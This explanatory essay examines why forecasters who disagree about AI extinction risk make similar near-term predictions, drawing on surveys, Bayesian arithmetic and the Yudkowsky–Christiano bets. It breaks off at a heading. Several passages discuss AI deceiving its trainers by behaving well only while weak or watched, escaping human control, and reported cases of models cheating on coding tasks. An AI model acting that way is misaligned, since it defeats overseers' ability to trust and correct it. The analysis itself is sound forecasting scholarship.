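# Why Disputes over AI Risk Yield Few Near-Term Predictions, and What That Does to Expert Disagreement

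## What do forecasters disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People who take this possibility seriously usually worry that someone could use a very capable system to design a biological weapon or cripple a country's infrastructure, or that the system itself could escape human control and resist attempts to shut it down. Some AI researchers, company heads and forecasters give such a catastrophe a substantial probability, while others who follow the same technology put the probability close to zero.

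People in the AI industry call a person's estimate of the risk their "p(doom)". These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote that the odds of human extinction within a decade were above 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that influential figures in the field had been giving similar estimates for years.

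### How far apart the estimates are

In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25% for AI risk. In May and June 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. LEAP is a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Its 339 experts come from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Amodei and the panel were answering different questions, so their numbers do not directly conflict.

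Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He gave no date and named no event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes another of his estimates, a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". The LEAP experts answered a narrower question. They estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their estimates rise to 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

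Neither wording matches existential catastrophe exactly. If AI systems permanently took over every government while killing few people, Amodei would presumably say that things had gone badly, but the LEAP question would resolve as "no". If an engineered plague killed one person in eight and civilization then recovered, the question would resolve as "yes", even though the catastrophe was not existential.

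Secondhand reports blur the wording further. In the same article, FRI attributes to Amodei a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades, but in the Axios report it links to, his quoted words mention neither extinction nor a time period. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the phrase and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

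Forecasts also depend heavily on the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in the same survey wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. That study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, whereas LEAP's 0.3% was for the death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people.

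Forecasters also differ in the conditions they attach to their estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put extinction at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and specified no period. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). FRI deliberately included conditions in its survey. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of the 10%-of-humanity catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

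How much of the disagreement is wording, then? Some of it, but a large part survives when everyone answers the same question. In 2023 a survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports. (Kauk put the question to 241 AI models too. They clustered around 10%, probably because they echo what people have published.)

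In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI risk to work on their dispute. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The concerned forecasters were all domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI or its risks. The skeptics were mainly superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had found a similar but smaller split in 2022.

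### What makes a forecast checkable

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is making a wild guess based on gut feeling (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Shendruk objects that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Both complaints concern where the number came from, but even a poorly founded number can be tested if its author states it in a form that events could show to be wrong.

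A testable forecast needs a date by which the event must happen, a measure of what counts as the event, and a resolution rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it happened. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would disastrously and permanently lose control of AI "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). This is clear enough as a warning, but it cannot be proved wrong as a forecast, because "meaningful" could be 2% or 40%, "very near term" could be one year or five, and nobody has written down which event would count as losing control.

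Operationalization means turning a vague claim into a question that can be resolved. For the claim that governments will soon start holding back dangerous AI, FRI asked the LEAP panel whether, and by when, the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

The rule was first tested on June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anyone who had made the vague claim could have said the order proved them right. FRI ruled that the order did not count, because the question was about initial release and the models had already been released. The precise wording gave the question a definite answer, but it also excluded a major government intervention,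 and a reader who looked only at the resolution would think that nothing had happened.

### How to score a forecast

Once questions resolve, a formula can turn probabilities and outcomes into marks. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to rain tomorrow:

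- If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An 80% forecast of rain scores −ln(0.8), about 0.22, if it rains and −ln(0.2), about 1.61, if it stays dry. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic score.

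Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would worsen it to 0.20, and hedging at 50% would worsen it to 0.25. A single result is still weak evidence of skill, because an honest 80% forecast should fail one time in five. A difference in average scores therefore means little until many questions have resolved.

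### How evidence should move an estimate

Scores compare forecasters after the fact. A separate piece of arithmetic, Bayes' rule, shows how far a new observation should change someone's mind. It is easiest in odds. Say that before looking outside you think there is a one-in-four chance that it rained overnight. Your prior odds are 1 to 3. Then you see that the car is wet. After a rainy night the car would be wet 90% of the time; after a dry one, what with dew and the neighbour's sprinkler, 15% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15 = 6, since a wet car is six times as probable if it rained. Multiply the prior odds by it:

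updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 3) × 6 = 2 to 1

The chance of overnight rain is now about 67%. If you had instead noticed the newspaper on the step, which is there as often after wet nights as after dry ones, the ratio would have been 1 and you would have learned nothing about the rain.

The ratio always compares two particular hypotheses. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on AI extinction risk and reported a ratio of 3,734 to 1. This is strong evidence that the talk raised people's estimates, compared with the hypothesis that shifts up and down were equally likely, but it is not evidence about whether the estimates are right.

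In FRI's 2023 study, the concerned group's estimate was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the skeptics' was 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832. If both groups saw evidence that they agreed was ten times as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not, the rule would raise the concerned group's estimate to 71% and the skeptics' to about 1.2%. The ratio would have to be about 208 to bring the skeptics to the 20% where the concerned group started. Evidence that strong is rare, and the two sides may also disagree about the ratio itself.

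### Three kinds of question inside one number

A single probability of catastrophe bundles together several beliefs, and people can agree on some of them while differing widely on the rest.

Of the subjects forecasters disagree about, AI's future capabilities have the most measurements. In August and September 2025, FRI asked its expert panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar award. The experts put the probability at 60%. In September 2026, with 14 years left in the forecast period, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, "Why would you ruin your career?", September 2026). Someone could have predicted the month of that proof and still have had no settled view on whether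 such a system would ever act against its operators.

One disagreement is about what AI systems will try to do. Christiano expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if they build it without more robust alignment. Someone else can agree that superintelligence is coming but doubt that people would lose control of it. At the Harvard event, Kestin raised one such doubt, suggesting that language models may be better able than earlier designs to interpret human goals because they learn from human writing.

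Forecasters also disagree about how society will respond. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would first frighten governments into protective rules. Williams's 70% rests on the assumption that this won't happen. Kestin and Soares also ruled it out by adding a clause to the 2023 survey question that told people to assume AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They put the question to an audience before a talk by Soares on extinction, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The clause may have pushed answers up, though people who chose to attend such a talk would probably have answered high anyway. Soares is a leading advocate of the view that the danger is extreme.

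To illustrate the loss-of-control route with invented numbers, suppose two people both give a 90% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will arrive this century. One thinks there is a 50% chance that such AI would try, and a 50% chance that society would then fail to stop it, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22%. The other puts those last two chances at 3% and 4%, which gives about 0.1%. Their final estimates differ by a factor of about 200, even though they agree on how likely the technology is to arrive.

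Real forecasters resemble this pair more than one might expect. In FRI's 2023 study, the skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gives those figures in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

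Agreement is closer still over short periods, even between forecasters whose estimates for this century differ more than a hundredfold. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is about 1% for the coming year. A concerned forecaster with that estimate is 99% confident that humanity will survive next year, and a skeptic is slightly more confident. If the year passes quietly, the likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that neither has much reason to change their estimate. Estimates as high as Williams's 70% in three years are an exception. They imply about a one-in-three chance each year, so a few quiet years with no regulation or slowdown would count heavily against them. Most concerned forecasters give much lower figures, and their near-term agreement with skeptics extends to questions other than the catastrophe itself. FRI had its two groups look for questions that would resolve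 by 2030 and bring their views closer together. According to Karger, the best question they found could be expected to close the gap by about one percentage point.

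## Why can opposite views of AI risk predict the same next few years?

Two widely read publications from April 2025 show how closely opposing views of AI can agree about the near term. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent soon afterwards. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, compares AI to electricity or the internet. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as expecting AI's large economic and social effects to occur "on the timescale of decades".

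In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise they found none. That November the two sides published a list of things they agreed on, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of it concerns "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. They agreed that:

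- AI may match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028;
- at the end of 2029 AI may still be unreliable at chores such as booking a flight on an ordinary website;
- strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029;
- in early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.

The forecast about science now looks too cautious. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), so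 whether Claude's work counts as "independently" done is partly open to dispute. Since both sides had signed the forecast, its failure does little to show which of them is right about the rest of the century.

### Both sides extend the same trends

Forecasters on both sides see the same test scores and product releases, and the safest forecast for the next year or two is usually that recent trends will continue. A record benchmark score next spring would surprise neither side, but they would disagree about what it meant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do very well on benchmarks but think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. They think a model can fix software bugs at a superhuman level in a test and still be unable to replace a software engineer, and that there will be many jobs that people do better for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks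 and real work but considers it smaller, and treats some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

In its 2023 study, FRI asked skeptics and concerned forecasters how likely AI was to solve at least one of a set of famous open mathematics problems by 2030. The set included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The median skeptic gave 20% and the median concerned forecaster 10%, so the less worried group thought this more likely. Both groups also estimated in advance how the result would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median would be 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

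People spent at most ten minutes on these forecasts, so the exact figures are not reliable. But Williams asks in a subheading whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and in 2023 neither group expected to learn much about the danger from a result of this kind.

Two sides can agree on the most likely outcome and still disagree about how likely the others are. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Asterisk reports that they only barely accepted "probably not before 2029", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor accepted it easily. Suppose one side gives strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2029 and the other gives it 2% (both numbers are invented). If it doesn't arrive by then, as both sides expect, the likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71, which only slightly favors the slower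 view. If it does arrive, the ratio is 15 to 1 in favor of the faster view.

### Many risk arguments begin above a threshold

Suppose two people disagree about whether the ice on a lake will hold a truck, but both expect it to hold a skater. Watching skaters all winter won't bring them closer to agreement, because their dispute is about a weight that nobody has put on the ice yet.

Many arguments for AI risk have this shape. In general form:

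1. Above some level of capability, an AI system could defeat every human attempt to stop it.
2. A system built with methods like today's would probably have goals that gave it a reason to do so.
3. Unless the methods improve in time, the first system above that level will therefore probably cause a catastrophe.

A system below the level could not take over the world whatever its goals, so someone who accepts the argument has no reason to expect a takeover this year. Someone who rejects the second premise doesn't expect one either.

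Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a well-known version of the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the central difficulty "navigating the gap between before and after", in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weak systems, but those ideas have to work on the first strong one.

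The skeptical forecast is also conditional on strong AGI not arriving soon. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. They expect it to take longer, because they think developers can't build it in a laboratory and will need a long period of real-world feedback. They accept that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if it arrived sooner. The *AI 2027* team agrees that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI. The two camps therefore describe the world before strong AGI in much the same way.

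This overlap lasts only while AI stays well below the threshold, and nobody knows exactly where that is. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might cease to be normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. As systems approach the threshold, the two sides' predictions should begin to differ, though they may not agree on how close the systems are.

### Good behavior fits both hypotheses

Yudkowsky and Soares think that never seeing a chatbot do anything hostile, even over years of daily use, is weak evidence that AI is safe. Developers reward friendly, helpful answers and correct the others until the model is reliably friendly. A system that had acquired something like concern for its users would pass this training, but so would one that had only learned which answers earn a reward and would act differently if it were stronger or thought nobody was watching. Training removes most of the visible difference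 between the two before the public uses the model.

To deal with the fact that a model is being watched, researchers can give it reason to believe that it is unobserved, or they can examine its internal workings. Everyone who signed the joint statement supports more research into those internal workings. The model's weakness is harder to get around. A tester can tell a model that it controls a power grid, but can't be sure the model believed it.

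Both sides in Asterisk also expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that safety tests miss, so a misbehaving model would not surprise either of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think other kinds of control will help contain the damage. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so the disagreement is again about AI above the threshold.

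### The dispute turns on slow or late events

The Forecasting Research Institute names four long-term questions that divided its concerned and skeptical forecasters: how soon AI will far surpass humans, what goals it will develop, how well society will respond, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would answer the last question. We would learn a good deal about hospitals and borders from a pandemic that killed a million people, but almost nothing about whether an AI could reach the last few thousand survivors on remote islands.

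FRI also asked its forecasters when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Events in 2028 are unlikely to contradict either date.

The two groups disagree less about risk over a longer period. One gave a 40% chance, and the other 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years. These outcomes included a halving of the population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the similar figures do not mean the groups agreed about existential catastrophe. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups were concerned about AI but strongly disagreed about when to be concerned. A forecaster who puts most of the danger in the 2040s and another who spreads it over the next ten centuries can have almost identical expectations for the next three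 years.

Society's response to AI is the part of this dispute most likely to produce early evidence, because governments and companies make decisions about AI all the time. During FRI's eight-week study in spring 2023, six of the eleven concerned forecasters lowered their risk estimates, and three of those six cited the growing policy response. However, a law passed in 2027 may no longer restrain anyone in 2045.

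### Long arguments leave room to reinterpret

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast, divides the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An observation can contradict a factual premise directly, but it usually bears on a causal premise only together with further assumptions. A person can often keep the causal premise by giving up one of those assumptions.

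Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of AI behaving badly. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks; in another, the chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". They write that the cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts", meaning the theory that training gives AI motives unlike human ones. Barnett and colleagues find the behavior in all six cases distinctly human, noting that Hitler, for example, was a real person. Neither group disputes what the models did, but they infer different motives from it, and a seventh case would probably get the same two readings.

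In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned forecasters were more willing than the skeptics to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. But optimism can also require several steps. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the concerned group began the summary of its position by saying that survival requires many things to go right. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

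When supporters of a theory reinterpret it to fit a new result, they should lose some confidence in it, and Bayes' rule can show how much. Suppose a supporter of a theory of AI risk gives 60% to a version on which current models would constantly sabotage their users' work, and 40% to a version on which they would behave well until they were powerful. If the models behave well, the second version survives, but that result had only a 40% chance under the theory as a whole. If it had a 90% chance under a rival theory, the odds on the risk theory against the rival should fall to 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44, of what they were. Supporters who move to the surviving version and say they expected this all along skip that reduction, and nobody can prove it unless they wrote down the 60% and the 40% beforehand.

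### How little one observation moves the odds

One hypothesis is that AI built with present methods is dangerous above the threshold, and another is that it is safe above the threshold. Suppose a new model, still below the threshold, has a 0.90 probability of going through its first year of wide use without seriously trying to escape human control if the first hypothesis is true, and 0.95 if the second is. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the reasoning above that a quiet year is likely under both hypotheses and early trouble is slightly more likely under the first.

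likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.947

Someone who starts at even odds should move to odds of 0.947 to 1, a 48.6% probability of danger. Ten independent observations with the same ratio would multiply the starting odds by 0.947 to the tenth power, about 0.58, and lower the probability to 36.8%.

| Starting probability of "dangerous" | After one quiet year | After ten independent ones |
|---|---|---|
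| 80% | 79.1% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 36.8% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

The people in the top and bottom rows both become less worried, but ten observations narrow the gap between them only from 75 percentage points to 67. The first person's odds remain 76 times the second's, because the observations multiply both people's odds by the same number. It would take 43 quiet years, each from a different independent model, to shift anyone's odds by a factor of ten.

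A serious escape attempt would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. Its probability is 0.10 under the dangerous hypothesis and 0.05 under the safe one, so a single attempt would double the odds of the dangerous hypothesis and offset the evidence from about 13 quiet years.

It matters a great deal whether the observations are independent. Ten models from companies that use similar data and training may all behave well for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten observations are no more informative than one, and the person who started at 50% should only go down to 48.6%. The same problem affects the millions of conversations people have with chatbots every day, which Barnett and colleagues treat as direct evidence against the danger. Even a ratio very close to 1 would settle the matter within weeks if each conversation were a separate test of a model's motives. But further pleasant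 conversations add almost nothing if training has simply taught the model to be pleasant in conversation.

### The case for expecting earlier signs

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. Their objection is still serious. The second premise of the threshold argument is about how present training methods shape a system's motives, so it ought to have consequences for the models those methods have already produced. Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about earlier systems, rather than a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they call the theory unfalsifiable if it makes none.

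Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection works only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all of the network's parameters directly, which they think is closer to how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If training shapes a model's motives that predictably, its good behavior in situations that were not in its training is evidence of what it would do with more power.

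Their other argument is that progress will be gradual. There is a long middle range between a powerless system and one that could conquer the world. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could easily shut the company down, but it couldn't easily wipe out humanity either. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same range. Some will be able to resist control only in some circumstances, and people will see them fail, survive the failure and correct the next version.

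Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy in which unfriendly dragons, however slowly they grow, wait until they are fully grown and then roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, which does not quite address the argument. A stronger objection is that some young dragons might not have the sense to wait. A system too weak to defeat humanity may also be bad at judging its chances, and if capabilities rise in small steps, a few such systems should try too early and fail. The analogy works if AI capabilities jump past this intermediate stage, or if systems learn to judge their chances before they are strong enough to win.

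The objection therefore most weakens two of the five reasons for overlap, the threshold and the ambiguity of good behavior. It also leaves less room for reinterpretation if the people making the risk argument write down what they expect of current models. It does not affect the other two reasons. Both sides would still extend the same trends, and a model's behavior in 2027 would still not show whether an advanced AI could kill everyone or how governments will act in the 2040s.

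In the worked example, the objection amounts to saying that 0.90 is too high. If present training really produced dangerous motives, and progress really were gradual, a quiet year might have a probability of only 0.60 on the dangerous hypothesis. Ten independent quiet years would then lower someone's probability of danger from 50% to about 1%. Failures would also become stronger evidence, each multiplying the odds of danger by eight. Eight quiet years and two failures would raise the probability from 50% to 62%. The result would therefore depend heavily on what counts as a failure, including whether Claude's cheating on coding tasks was one.

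## What happened when opponents looked for near-term bets?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both take seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone, but in 2021 they disagreed about how much warning there would be. On September 14, Yudkowsky commented in a chat channel on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two began to debate. "Takeoff" is their word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They didn't expect argument to settle the question, so they looked for predictions about the next few years that one of them would get wrong.

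### Smooth or abrupt

Christiano expected AI to transform the economy in stages. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that it would double over a four-year period, and that this period would end before output first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make than the invention itself. When many companies want the same thing, one of them will build the worse version first, and that version will already be worth a lot of money. An AI that can do AI research alone should therefore arrive after one that helps researchers work twice as fast.

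Yudkowsky's main scenario had no such stage. In it, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies out, with about 1/22,000 of the original number left after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, the number grows to about 22,000 times the original over the same period. Yudkowsky also expected regulation to hide much of the AI progress before the end. For example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car but still be waiting for approval when its AI destroyed the world.

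Yudkowsky relied heavily on the example of chimpanzees. He argued that a human brain resembles a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a fairly small change in design must have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and would make such improvements one at a time. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) thought Christiano had the stronger argument on this point. He also reports that Christiano still gave an abrupt takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so the two men disagreed less than their arguments suggest.

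Whether takeoff is smooth or abrupt affects what safety researchers should do now. If it is smooth, they can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments will have some warning. If it is abrupt, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can try them out.

### Why the bets kept falling through

Both theories were consistent with present trends continuing for the next few years. As Alexander put it, "These worlds look the same until you are dead." Yudkowsky similarly said at the time that both men knew the research on superforecasting and that each would extrapolate any straight-line trend he could find.

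Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky had to expect different things anyway. Yudkowsky often said that people who believed in gradual progress had been surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, by the language model GPT-3, and by AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If so, Christiano argued, the two of them must have had different expectations before those systems appeared, and should have different ones now. He expected fewer breaks in trends than Yudkowsky did. He also thought that if a small project could end the world out of nowhere, other small projects should occasionally produce a $100-billion-a-year product the same way.

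Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and let Yudkowsky choose. He suggested topics such as benchmark scores, translation, self-driving cars, investment in AI, the value of AI companies and even progress in solar power. Undramatic bets could still be informative. Suppose Yudkowsky gave each of five independent, surprising jumps a 20% chance and Christiano gave each 5%. If none happened, the likelihood ratio would be (0.95 ÷ 0.80) to the fifth power, or about 2.4 to 1 in Christiano's favor.

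Yudkowsky doubted that he and Christiano would ever agree on terms. In a later discussion with them, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed taking a basket of AI performance measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky predicted that he would point to a trend, Christiano would offer to bet that it would continue, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend. Each thought his own theory fitted the ordinary world, so each would look up the same data before naming a number. Yudkowsky was also especially reluctant to bet against a benchmark trend, because developers work to raise whatever score people are watching.

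His deeper objection was that these measures had little to do with his theory. He thought of the first AI able to outthink humanity as something that happens one day, like the Wright brothers' first flight. Someone in 1902 who had carefully charted the cost of travel would not have seen that flight coming. Cotra replied that this was no surprise on Christiano's view, because hardly anyone was trying to improve "height flown". Christiano trusted trends in things that many people were working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and the first plane had no immediate effect on those.

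Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet over Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Christiano expected its value to start small, perhaps below $10 million a year, and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast of smooth growth. Christiano also thought Codex might fail to make money, so he wanted a single figure, with one of them betting above it and the other below. They did not agree on a bet.

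Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet, since Yudkowsky thought world output was much more likely to double in four years if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would drive four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could not win that bet until 2045, or until the world was visibly about to end. Christiano admitted this was unsatisfying.

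Christiano complained that a view without near-term consequences may be true, but its holder can't keep claiming that events have proved it right. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano didn't need an opponent and could publish his own forecast for the next five years. If Christiano beat the superforecasters, Yudkowsky would give him credit. Both points are fair, but Christiano's is harder to answer for anyone who cites AlphaGo as a victory, because nobody can check that claim without the probabilities from before the match.

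The transcript did change some readers' minds. Alexander describes a survey in which readers placed themselves on a scale from 1 (agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (agreeing with Yudkowsky). The median answer was 5 before they read the transcript and 7 afterwards, though only 35 people responded.

### The Olympiad bet

That November they found that they differed on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad sets school students six very hard problems each year, and about 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Yudkowsky suspected that he expected more of AI in mathematics than Christiano did. The forecast on the website Metaculus was about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled it. Christiano began below 4%, then went up to 8% after looking at past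 exams and noticing that four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the terms of a bet in which he and Yudkowsky staked their credibility. Yudkowsky would win if an AI could take gold under the contest's time limits at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Its developers had to build it before that year's contest, so that it could not have seen the problems, but they did not have to publish it. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and gave a rule for identifying that problem.

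In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Each company's system scored 35 points out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his weblog. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* reports that the Olympiad's organizers graded DeepMind's answers. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the bet resolved "yes" and he confirmed the result. By his rule, the sixth problem was the hardest on the 2025 paper, so both results were consistent with his view on that side question.

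The likelihood ratio follows directly from the two stated probabilities:

| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | about 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

A reader who had trusted both men equally should, on these numbers, now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Because both thought gold unlikely, the success shifted trust toward Yudkowsky much more than a failure would have shifted it toward Christiano. It would take between seven and eight failures on similar bets to cancel one success. Christiano wrote that he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

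Even 2 to 1 may be too generous. One commenter thought readers should raise Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that a small update was reasonable. His low estimate was also not unusual, as most forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament underestimated AI on this question too.

### What the gold medals show about abrupt progress

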